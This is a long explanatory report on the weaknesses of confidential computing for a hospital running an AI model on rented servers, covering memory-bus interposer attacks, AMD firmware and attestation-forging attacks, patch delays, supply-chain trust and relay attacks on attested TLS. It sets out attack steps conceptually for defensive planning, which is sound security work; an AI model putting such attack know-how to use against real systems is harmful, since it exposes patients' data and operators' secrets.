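The researchers used this access to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory in plaintext. They then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation status did not change. They also replaced the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one. The processor signed this false measurement, so a virtual machine with a backdoor could pass attestation as the trusted one.

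TDX has a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, that prevents an attacker from tampering with memory encrypted under another virtual machine's key. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers demonstrated the attacks on other customers' machines only in the default mode. Forging the measurement works in both modes because the attacker's virtual machine is encrypted under the attacker's own key.

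The forgery is the more serious result for the hospital, because an attacker can start a false virtual machine and use it to request the scan key from the broker without touching the hospital's genuine machine. The stronger mode is still worth requesting. Intel (2025) says it adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM and is available on fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 processors with P-cores. It probably does not help against TEE.fail, which only reads memory, so an integrity check would have no changes to detect.

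TEE.fail and DDRop also require different repairs. A key stolen with TEE.fail keeps working elsewhere after the attacker removes the equipment, until someone revokes its certificate. DDRop leaves the key in the processor, so the attacker needs a server fitted with the device to produce false reports. DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestation only for Intel's TDX.

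### Is this the vendors' problem?

Rezabek and colleagues explain that memory encryption is supposed to protect against someone who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere, but that Intel and AMD explicitly exclude protection against devices attached to the memory connection of a running server.

Intel says it stated in 2021 that its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and no protection against altered or old data. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*,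 about an attack by some of the researchers behind Battering RAM.

A vendor can still fix a flaw it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on AMD's security processor. AMD began releasing updates against it in December 2025. It probably did so because new firmware could solve the problem, whereas Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption circuits in its existing processors.

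The researchers answer that customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe its purpose as protecting data even from the cloud provider, who has access to the building. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain systems that accepted any machine with a valid report, wherever it was, although the vendors had designed the technology for guarded data centres.

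The vendors are right that their technical documents did not promise protection against this kind of physical attack, but the researchers are also right that many customers think they are buying it. The claim that "even the cloud provider cannot read your data" is reasonable if it refers to an administrator working remotely, but false if the provider is willing to attach a device to the server. Intel tells users to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and Chuang and colleagues similarly tell them to make sure they trust their cloud.

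### How much it matters in three places

A hospital that runs servers in its own guarded data centre does not need to protect the scans from the data centre's operator, so the remaining danger is a dishonest technician or contractor who spends time alone with a server. Locked racks, visitor records, cameras and a rule that two people must be present for hardware work make that harder, and inspections could find an unfamiliar device between a memory module and the board. After any unexplained access, the hospital should treat the server's attestation key as stolen.

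The software company that owns the diagnostic model has much weaker protection there, because its weights are on a machine that the hospital controls, and the hospital could spend as long as it liked on an attack. A list of approved machines would not help, because the server is where the contract says it should be. The company has to rely on the hospital's honesty, the contract and the consequences of being caught. If the weights are very valuable, it may prefer to run the model on its own servers.

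Large cloud providers have better physical security than most hospitals. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and says Amazon and Microsoft have comparable sites. A stranger would struggle to get in, and an employee who attached a device would risk leaving traces or alerting colleagues. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own customers.

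That argument applies to the provider as a business but not to everyone who can reach its servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes compelled access as the less visible danger, since a provider may have to cooperate without telling the customer. A hospital worried mainly about remote administrators and other tenants can reasonably use a large cloud. If it also has to protect records from the government of the provider's country, it should not rely on memory encryption.

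If a host is unknown, the attacker may own the building, the server and the network connection. An attacker who does has no need to bribe anyone and no one else around to notice, and the attack equipment costs less than many servers. Manifold Labs requires frequent attestation from its anonymous hosts, but even that would not expose an owner who can forge each report. A hospital should not send patient data to an unknown host based on an attestation report alone.

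The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop accepting arbitrary machines as trusted members. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further admission checks or added them. The assessment also notes that using several operators makes altered results easier to detect, because one honest operator can produce a different answer. But data can leak from any operator that holds a copy, so a hospital that sends its scans to five unknown hosts makes a leak more likely.

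### Lists of machines in known places

Ordinary attestation shows that a report came from a certain kind of processor, but not where that processor is. However, the evidence also contains or leads to an identifier for the individual chip. An organisation can list the chips in its guarded data centres and have a key broker refuse keys to any other chip.

Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, turns such a list into certificates. The organisation signs a certificate for each machine's chip identifier. The verifier does its usual checks, then compares the identifier in the chip maker's evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. Sakurai uses the chip identifier instead of the attestation key because that key changes with every update to the processor's trusted firmware.

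This check works even against an attacker who has stolen a key with TEE.fail. If the attacker takes the key from a server in a private workshop, Intel's certificate still ties the key to that server's chip, so a forged report leads to an identifier that is not on the hospital's list. In Sakurai's tests, the check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The method also supports AMD and Arm, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

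The list's protection depends on the security of the places on it, and Sakurai explicitly does not cover attackers who can physically reach a listed machine. A technician who steals a key from a listed machine could forge reports from anywhere until the organisation revokes the key's certificate. The organisation can do this without waiting for the chip maker, but it first has to notice the theft.

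Someone may also have stolen the key before the organisation bought the server. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's attestation identity when it enters service, which Intel's processors allow. Organisations should also revoke the certificates of machines they sell.

Vendors offer narrower versions. AMD lets a registered cloud provider use an attestation key whose certificate ties its attestation reports to that provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a statement about its machines, but only for SGX and TDX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written in the first half of 2026, says the tools for these endorsements had not yet shipped. By September, Sakurai was describing them as part of Intel's attestation software.

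Rezabek and colleagues use the server's TPM as a second root of trust. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and their protocol ties the TPM's report to the confidential virtual machine's report, so both have to come from the same server. The design relies on the provider for physical security. Sakurai objects that the TPM adds its own weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report. The delay hardly matters to a hospital that attests once per batch of scans, but adding another component that can fail is a more serious problem.

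A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that particular machines are under a provider's control. It can cover providers that do not sign anything themselves, but checking every processor by hand does not scale well.

Hospitals cannot assume that a large provider supplies proof of location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no Google signature showing that they ran in its data centres. The author could start Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a link between the processor and Google's infrastructure. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro system did supply a signed link, but Nitro does not encrypt memory in the way Intel's and AMD's designs do, so the customer has to trust Amazon with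 the data.

The hospital should ask its provider for signed evidence of who controls each machine and set its key broker to require it. A signed certificate is easier to maintain than a fixed list because the provider can issue one for each new server.

### Measuring where a machine is

A customer can also estimate a server's location from how quickly it answers over the network. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a fast answer sets an upper limit on the distance:

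maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested this on a rented B200 GPU. The nearest measuring point received an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, so the server could be no more than 79 kilometres away. Combining 168 such measurements placed the server within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

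The result depends heavily on having measuring points nearby. In a test with only 30 measuring points and a claimed site in Sofia, the method ruled out nine of the 11 false locations but could not exclude Reykjavik.

A host can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than physics allows. It could still relay the request to a machine in the right place. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by combining the location test with a timing fingerprint of the individual GPU, which the customer must record beforehand.

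Even a perfect measurement of this kind would identify only a region, and an attacker's workshop could be across the street from the data centre, well within 44 kilometres. The method is better suited to checking that a provider keeps data in the agreed country than to ruling out TEE.fail or DDRop. Alpay and Alpay say that it does not protect secrets during processing and that vendor attestation is stronger where the hardware supports it.

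### Redesigned memory encryption

Only new hardware can remove the weakness. To stop attacks like TEE.fail, the processor would have to encrypt the same value differently each time. To stop DDRop, it would also have to detect when memory returns old data. "Battering RAM" calls for a fundamental redesign of memory encryption, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining these protections with very large memories needs more research.

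*YAVIN* proposes a research design that puts trusted circuits in the memory as well as the processor. The two would share cryptographic state and authenticate the data they exchange, so the design would not depend on the wires between them being secure. Adopting something like it would require changes to both processors and memory modules.

Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because Intel discontinued the better-protected PC version of SGX for performance reasons. Servers bought today will keep the weakness for as long as they run. A hospital buying or renting new servers should ask whether the memory encryption is randomised and whether it guarantees freshness, because memory listed as "encrypted" on a data sheet may have neither property.

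## Can it be defeated through software alone?

An attacker who controls a server's software can sometimes defeat the protection without physical access to the machine. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers repeatedly broke into AMD's confidential virtual machines this way, and some of their attacks also produced false attestation reports. Unlike the memory-bus weaknesses in the previous section, most of these flaws have a fix that existing servers can install, though it may take months to arrive. A verifier can often tell from the evidence whether a server has the fix.

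### Who controls the host's software

The attacks below need administrator rights on the host, usually control of the hypervisor and sometimes also of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor. These attacks still matter because confidential virtual machines are meant to keep out people with this access. SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* identifies the likely attackers as a cloud provider's rogue employees and skilled intruders who have broken into its systems.

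An intruder might start as an ordinary cloud customer. In October 2026, *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM* (Cimpanu, 2026) described a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that let a program break out of a rented virtual machine and run code on the host. A month later, *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that researchers had read 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean server's memory from a virtual machine. Memory encryption should protect a confidential virtual machine from this kind of simple reading, but a tenant who takes over the host could go on to use the attacks described below.

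### Misleading AMD's security processor

On AMD servers the root of trust is the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small processor inside the chip that runs only AMD's firmware. When the server starts, the PSP sets up a table in main memory that lists the owner and permitted uses of each page (a small block of memory). The hardware checks the table at every memory access and blocks the hypervisor's access to pages that belong to a confidential virtual machine. SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, depends on this table.

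The PSP's writes reach memory over the chip's internal network, the Infinity Fabric, and the BIOS configures part of that network. AMD explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted because motherboard makers and cloud providers control it, so the PSP is supposed to detect malicious configurations.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an altered BIOS could change the routing so that the PSP's writes never reached the table. The table stayed empty, but the PSP still reported a successful start, and the hypervisor could then grant itself access. The researchers switched on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which opened its memory to the host. They also made a malicious image pass as a trusted one. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack always succeeds and needs no code inside the victim's virtual machine (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric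 to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

Mior, another attack from ETH Zurich, achieves the same result through a separate flaw. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team diverted the PSP's reads and writes to a graphics card it controlled. The team believes the PSP checks the values it writes by reading them back. The card could return the right values, so the check passed even though part of the real table was never set up. All 1,000 attempts to read and write a protected machine's memory worked, even with the optional feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor turned on.

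The researchers' own page, *Mior* (2026), calls the attack software-only. It needs a suitable device in the server, but AI servers already contain GPUs, so an attacker might not have to install anything. In a second test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the PSP signed reports that described the harmless image. In the hospital example, the key broker would send the scan key to the attacker's machine, as with DDRop, but nobody would have visited the data centre.

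A third attack, Staleus, requires control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS. Processor cores keep recent data in caches, so main memory can briefly hold an older copy. The chip normally ensures that every part sees the latest version. In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found a setting that makes the PSP ignore the caches. The PSP then reads old data, and a core can overwrite what the PSP has just written. The researchers used this to falsify the PSP's protected record for a virtual machine, which holds the machine's attestation data and the rule on debugging. The machine remained fully attested while the hypervisor read and changed its memory.

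AMD and the researchers disagree about how difficult this is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says a practical attack depends on precise timing, whereas Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate without having to step through the victim's program. They ran the attack on two processor models, so a hospital should probably use their figure for planning.

Two related attacks suggest a wider problem with the design. *RMPocalypse* (2025) affected every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP, and *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the PSP write values the attacker chose. The PSP's firmware was genuine in all these cases, but it relied on routes and settings that an untrusted party could change, and the evidence did not show the change.

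### Leaks and changes while the virtual machine runs

Other attacks exploit the way the processor runs programs rather than the start-up process. StackWarp alters a protected program's behaviour without reading its memory. Programs keep temporary data, such as where to return after a subtask, in an area called the stack, and the processor tracks the current position in it. A hypervisor can use an undocumented control bit to shift that position, so the program continues with the wrong data or jumps to the wrong place. The attacker's code has to run on the same processor core as the victim, which is possible when hyperthreading lets two programs share a core.

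Theobald (2026), in *StackWarp*, reports that researchers at the German institute CISPA used the attack to reconstruct a 2048-bit private key from faulty signatures, log in without the correct password and run their own code in the protected machine's kernel. None of this would change the launch measurement, because the attack comes after launch. An attacker with code in the kernel could read the hospital's scans once the key broker had released the key.

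AMD rated StackWarp 3.2 out of 10, or "low". According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the score assumes no loss of confidentiality and is reduced because the attacker needs administrator rights. Neither point fits this use well, because the researchers obtained a private key and a confidential virtual machine is supposed to withstand the administrator. A hospital that installs updates in order of severity would probably install this one far too late.

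*SKYFALL*, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, describes gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of data leaks, disclosed in July 2025. These leaks occur because a processor keeps recently used data in one of several slots in its cache and predicts the slot from a short code computed from the address. Different addresses can have the same code, so a program can briefly receive someone else's data. In Skyfall, the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of the machine's saved state in the cache, where the hypervisor can read it.

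The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. It made this easier by changing the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, which hold the values in current use. A real attacker could not change an attested kernel, but the team says a known technique lets the hypervisor advance the victim step by step to the same point. Skyfall's access to main memory is much more limited.

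TDXRay is a set of host programs that trace which parts of its memory a confidential virtual machine uses under Intel's TDX, down to blocks of a few dozen bytes. The contents stay encrypted, but the pattern of memory use can reveal information about them. For example, a language model's software looks up each piece of a prompt in a table, and different words lead to different entries. An observer who can distinguish the entries may be able to work out some of the text.

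AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to the research because similar techniques work on AMD's processors. AMD considers these techniques known and out of scope, offers no fix, and recommends writing software whose memory use does not depend on secrets. Cryptographers have done this for years, but most AI software was not written that way. The hospital's auditor should therefore ask the software company how its program handles text in patient records. This leak is separate from the timing information that an observer can collect from the link to the GPU.

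### Faults in the root's own code

In the attacks above, AMD's PSP worked correctly but received false information. A root of trust can also be flawed itself, as two cases show.

Microcode is the built-in code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD signs microcode updates, and the processor checks the signature before accepting them. In February 2025, AMD announced a fix for a flaw that Google researchers had found in this check. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a virtual machine under SEV-SNP. The attack did not require stealing AMD's signing key. AMD rated the severity "high" and issued new microcode for all affected platforms. Some also needed new PSP firmware before an attestation report could confirm the fix.

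In the other case, researchers in 2026 found flaws in the TPM reference code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for manufacturers to use in their products. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes one that can let an attacker with elevated rights on the machine decrypt certain messages without the TPM's private key, by measuring how long the TPM takes to decrypt them.

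Some of these messages protect the certification of attestation keys. Before a certificate authority certifies such a key, it sends a secret that only the genuine TPM should be able to decrypt, and the TPM releases the secret only if the new key belongs to it. Someone who can decrypt the message another way can obtain a valid certificate for a key made in ordinary software, then use that key to sign anything, including a list of perfect start-up measurements. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) reported in August that fixes had been available since May. Other manufacturers that used the same reference code may have the same flaw, so a buyer should ask each of them. The flaw also matters for designs that use a TPM as a second root of trust beside the processor's own.

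The table lists the cases. The date given for each fix is when the vendor supplied it to server makers or other customers, which is earlier than most hospitals could install it.

| Flaw | Made public | Access needed | Processors | Could attestation mislead? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | AMD Zen 5 tested; fixes for Zen 3 to 5 | Yes, forged reports | November–December 2025 |
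| Staleus | June 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD Zen 4 and 5 | Yes, the exposed machine stays attested | November–December 2025 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a GPU | AMD Zen 5 tested; Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | Yes, forged reports | PSP firmware August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD Zen 3 to 5 | No forgery shown, but the report covers only the launch | June–December 2025 |
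| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC | No forgery shown | Microcode August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| TDXRay | May 2026 | Host software | Intel with TDX; AMD says similar techniques are already known | No forgery shown | None from AMD |
| Microcode signature | February 2025 | Administrator rights | AMD Zen 1 to 5 | Yes, until reports could show the repair | Announced February 2025 |
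| TPM reference code | August 2026 | Elevated rights | AMD's TPM, possibly others | Yes, falsified attestation keys | May 2026 |

CISPA says StackWarp affects Zen 1 through Zen 5, while AMD lists its first two server generations as unaffected, probably because they do not support SEV-SNP.

### How a verifier recognises a repaired server

An AMD attestation report includes version numbers for the PSP's firmware and for the microcode. When AMD fixes a flaw, it publishes the lowest version that includes the fix, and the hospital can set its verifier to reject anything older. Servers running older versions then get no keys until the provider updates them.

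The required number depends on the processor. For the Fabricked repair, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) requires at least 5 on the EPYC 9005 series and at least 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series. The 7003 series needs at least 29 and an additional marker. For StackWarp, the verifier must check the microcode number instead, and the minimum differs even between variants of the same series. AMD gives no such number for the 8004 series, so the hospital would have to rely on the provider's assurance that the repair is in place.

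A dishonest host must not be able to claim a higher firmware version than it has. AMD's chips derive the attestation key from the firmware version and a secret in the chip, and AMD's certificate for the key includes that version. Old firmware cannot produce the key for a newer version. The verifier therefore has to compare the version in the attestation report with the version in the certificate, a check that Meta's verifier at first left out.

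This also works against the forged reports in Fabricked and Mior. Those attacks falsify a virtual machine's measurement but do not replace the PSP's firmware, so the signature of an unpatched PSP should still identify it as unpatched. The protection is weaker if the attacker controls the PSP itself. A May bulletin from AMD (2026) describes a flaw that could let a host administrator run code on the PSP. That code could write any version number into a report, and only the link between key and version would reveal that the number was false.

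Some repairs do not show up in these numbers. CISPA advises operators to switch off hyperthreading on machines that need high integrity, a setting that AMD's report records separately. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three leaks between programs within one virtual machine. To fix them, customers have to patch their own operating system, then stop and restart the virtual machine. For the hospital, that means a new image, a new launch measurement and another round of approval.

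Updating the server does not undo earlier damage. If an attacker used the TPM flaw to get a false attestation key certified in March, the certificate is still valid after the update in May. The certificate authority has to revoke it, and if nobody knows which certificates are false, it is safest to replace every certificate issued to a vulnerable machine. The hospital should also encrypt its stored scans with new keys if an unrepaired server ever held the old ones, although it can do nothing about scans an attacker has already copied.

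### How long a customer may wait

The Mior and Skyfall attacks show that a fix can take months to reach customers. AMD lists new PSP firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. But it tells customers to get a BIOS update from their server maker, which first needs a larger package from AMD, the platform firmware. AMD planned to deliver this package in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. The Hacker News reported both attacks on 13 November, and the Mior team has published its code.

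Suppose the server maker receives the Mior package in mid-December and takes six weeks to adapt and test it. The cloud provider and the hospital then need two weeks to install it and approve the new reference values. The repair is in place in the second week of February 2027, six months after AMD's first fix and almost three months after the attack became public.

Six weeks is an assumption, but AMD's part of the wait is often longer. For StackWarp, AMD released separate microcode on 14 July 2025. The platform firmware followed 52 days later for the 7003 series and 154 days later for the 9004 series. Large cloud providers can probably move faster because they can load some microcode updates without waiting for a new BIOS. A hospital with a few servers of its own usually depends on the server maker.

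The order was better for Fabricked, because the fix came before the details were public. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, server makers had the firmware by mid-December, and AMD published the details on 14 April 2026. Customers who installed every update promptly were safe before most attackers could have heard of the flaw, but those who wanted a reason before taking a server out of service had none until April.

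While it waits for the Mior repair, the hospital has to choose a minimum version. If it requires the repaired version immediately, its broker will reject every server that lacks it and the scans will go unread, but keeping the old minimum means accepting servers whose reports an attacker could forge. Keeping the old minimum is probably reasonable for some weeks with a large provider, since a rogue administrator would have to alter the BIOS as well as the hypervisor. The hospital can record that decision in its risk assessment with an end date. It could also move the most sensitive work to its own servers or to a different processor. It should stop using servers run by an unknown host, because the host controls the BIOS.

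Verifiers also have to raise the minimum firmware version each time a new vulnerability is repaired. Mior worked on firmware from before the Fabricked repair and is unrelated to that repair, so a verifier that had raised its minimum in April still accepted vulnerable servers all summer.

### Code that nobody can change

A flaw in a chip's read-only start-up code stays in every chip already sold, because even the manufacturer cannot replace that code.

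AMD's faulty microcode check is in read-only memory. A processor typically loads microcode updates at start-up, so each start begins with the faulty check. AMD's repair is newer microcode that blocks malicious updates once the processor has loaded it. The host's software controls whether the processor loads the repair. The hospital therefore needs a report showing that it was loaded, because otherwise it would have to trust the provider to install a protection against the provider.

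Such a repair is possible only if later code can correct the flaw. Suppose instead that the flaw exposed the secret from which the chip derives its keys. An attacker with that secret could compute the attestation key for any firmware version, including unreleased ones, so requiring a minimum version would not keep the attacker out. AMD would have to revoke the chip's certificates, and the owner would have to buy a new chip.

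Other fixed parts can have the same problem. Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, reports attacks on Windows disk encryption that cut the time to guess a six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days. PCs with vulnerable AMD processors probably need only a new BIOS, but those with the affected Winbond flash chips need new hardware.

### Are Intel's and Arm's designs safer?

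The evidence does not show that Intel is a safer choice than AMD, even though nearly all the attacks in this section are on AMD, because researchers have been able to study AMD much more closely. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine how both companies check the internal network's configuration, but they gave up on Intel because its mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. For AMD, they had documentation, open-source code and firmware they could reverse-engineer. The same ETH Zurich group then found a series of related flaws. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) already noted a substantial amount of earlier work on AMD's technology by universities and industry.

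Researchers and Intel itself have found flaws in TDX too. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes attacks from 2024 in which a hypervisor sends false interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current work) to confidential virtual machines, including AMD's and Intel's. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Intel and AMD had disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some of the vulnerabilities did not yet have a finished fix.

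Schlüter and Shinde say Staleus does not apply to Intel's TDX or Arm's equivalent, CCA, because neither relies on a separate security processor as its root of trust. Intel also supplies signed software for each type of platform, whereas AMD lets the motherboard maker program many settings and checks them afterwards. That may well make Intel's start-up harder to subvert, but outsiders can hardly test this while the mechanism is secret.

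Even less is known about Arm. Schlüter and colleagues wrote in 2026 that CCA was specified but not yet in production, so there were no commercial servers to attack. Arm's processors share some general weaknesses with Intel's and AMD's. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, describes a leak that affects processors from all three makers, although its targets are web browsers, language runtimes and the operating system kernel.

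A hospital choosing a server can therefore learn more from how quickly the vendor and the provider have delivered past fixes, and whether the attestation report shows each fix, than from the number of published attacks. A key broker that accepts more than one make of processor would also let the hospital move its work to another make when the next flaw appears.

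## Who has to be trusted for the proof to hold?

Even if nobody has broken the hardware, a valid proof depends on the company that made the chip, the people who built and delivered the machine, the publisher of the reference values, the verifier, and the designer of the connection that carries the evidence. In 2026, researchers showed that several products could prove that a genuine protected machine existed without proving that the client was connected to it. A hospital can depend less on most of these parties, but it always has to trust the chip maker.

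| Party | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certifies a key that is not in a genuine chip, or signs malicious firmware | Open designs; a second signature from the owner |
| Factory and shippers | Copy a chip's secret or swap a part | A signed list of parts, checked on arrival |
| Publisher of reference values | Approves a flawed or malicious version | Reproducible builds and public logs |
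| Verifier | Accepts bad evidence or rejects good evidence | A verifier the hospital runs itself |
| Designer of the connection | Lets one machine's evidence vouch for another | Evidence tied to the session's keys |

### The chip maker, the factory and the delivery

A verifier accepts a processor's report because its certificates lead back to the chip maker's root key. Whoever controls that key can certify a key pair made on an ordinary laptop as belonging to a genuine processor, and the verifier can't tell the difference. The maker also signs the chip's firmware, so it could release a version that leaks data and still passes every check. A government might order the maker to do this, or a thief might do it with a stolen key.

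Carelessness alone can undermine the proof. In 2024, the security firm Binarly reported that secure boot on hundreds of computer models relied on a key that a firmware supplier had meant only for testing. The key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and its private half had leaked.

Someone in the factory who copies a chip's secret as it is written into the fuses can impersonate that chip for as long as verifiers accept the secret. If the chip generates its own secret, people in the factory have less to copy. During delivery, the main danger is that someone swaps a part. NIST's practice guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) demonstrates a check for this on laptops and servers. The manufacturer lists the machine's components in a signed certificate tied to the machine's TPM, and the buyer compares the list with the machine on arrival and again during use.

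Comparing a machine's parts with the factory's list should reveal a replaced drive or network card, but a part that somebody had tampered with before the list was made would look correct. The check also relies on components to identify themselves, which an interposer on the memory wires does not do, so someone still has to open the case and look for one.

### Reference values and verifiers

Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that nearly every business laptop and server can produce measurements, but that the infrastructure to verify them is missing. A hospital therefore often depends on the software's developer to say which hashes are good, and that developer could approve a version that leaks scans.

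A reproducible build lets an outsider check part of the company's work. The hospital's auditor compiles the published source code with the same tools and settings, and should get a bit-for-bit identical image with the same hash. This takes some effort, because details such as dates and file order can make two builds of the same code differ. A match shows that the image came from that source code, but somebody still has to read the code.

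A public log makes it harder for the company to show its auditor one version and run another. Such logs usually use a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Changing an old entry would change the root hash, so anyone who had kept the earlier root could detect the change. A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show the hospital only one, so users and researchers need to compare the root hashes they receive.

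The verifier is often a service run by the chip maker or the cloud provider. It could approve a bad server by mistake or under pressure, and if it went offline, the hospital's broker could not release any keys. Running a verifier in-house avoids both problems. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe this arrangement in their product Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' confidential data. The user's own software checks the evidence against a policy file the user controls. The software still needs certificates and revocation lists from the chip maker, so the hospital would make its own judgement from the maker's information.

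### A valid report from the wrong machine

The hospital's software would normally reach the rented server over TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. The two sides begin with a handshake, exchanging messages from which they compute the session keys. The server signs the handshake with its private key to prove its identity. In *attested TLS*, the server also supplies evidence from the hardware, usually during the handshake, so the client learns what software it is about to talk to.

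The processor that signs the evidence has no information about the connection, so software in the virtual machine has to link the evidence to the connection by putting a value from the connection into a free field of the attestation report. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven possible values with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. All seven allowed a relay attack, in which a client accepts evidence from a different machine.

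Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, describe the simplest case, in which the report contains only a nonce from the client. Applied to the hospital, it would go like this:

1. The hospital's software opens a connection and sends a nonce. An attacker who controls the host answers in place of the hospital's virtual machine.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine confidential virtual machine that runs the approved image.
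3. The genuine machine returns a signed report with the nonce in it.
4. The attacker forwards this report to the hospital.
5. The hospital finds a valid signature, the right measurement and a fresh nonce, so it accepts the connection. But it has agreed its session keys with the attacker, who can now read whatever it sends.

If the client also checks the server's name, the attacker needs a certificate for that name.

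Putting the server's public key in the report blocks this version of the attack, because the attacker cannot sign the handshake without the matching private key. But an attacker who has a copy of the private key can sign the handshake, and the rest of the attack works as before. The attacker does not need the genuine machine's session keys, because the attacker and the hospital have agreed on a separate set.

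The underlying problem is that TLS computes the key that protects the actual data only after the server has finished its part of the handshake, so evidence sent during the handshake cannot include anything derived from that key. Sardar and colleagues describe this as attaching evidence to a server that the client has not yet authenticated.

In a *diversion attack*, the attacker steers the client to another machine whose secrets the attacker has already extracted. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze notes that the cloud provider decides which machine runs a job, so a single compromised machine could be enough. Sakurai argues that a list of machines in guarded places counters diversion, because the hospital would refuse any machine not on the list.

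### The seven methods and the affected products

Sardar and colleagues grade each method by how closely it ties the evidence to the session. Level 1 ties the evidence to the secret that both sides compute in the handshake, level 2 to the key that encrypts the later handshake messages, and level 3 to the key that encrypts the client's data. A method that reaches one level also reaches those below it. The hospital needs level 3 because the key at that level encrypts its scans.

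The table combines the results that Sardar and colleagues published in early September 2026 with a slightly later update on who uses what. The "early exporter" is a value that TLS derives from the client's first message, which contains the client's half of the key exchange.

| Value placed in the report | Highest level | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | None | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
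| Separate attestation nonce | None | No product listed |
| Early exporter | 1 | No product listed |
| Server's public key | None | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | 1 | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | None | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | 1 | A draft internet standard, since withdrawn |
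| Sardar and colleagues' own proposal | 2 | |

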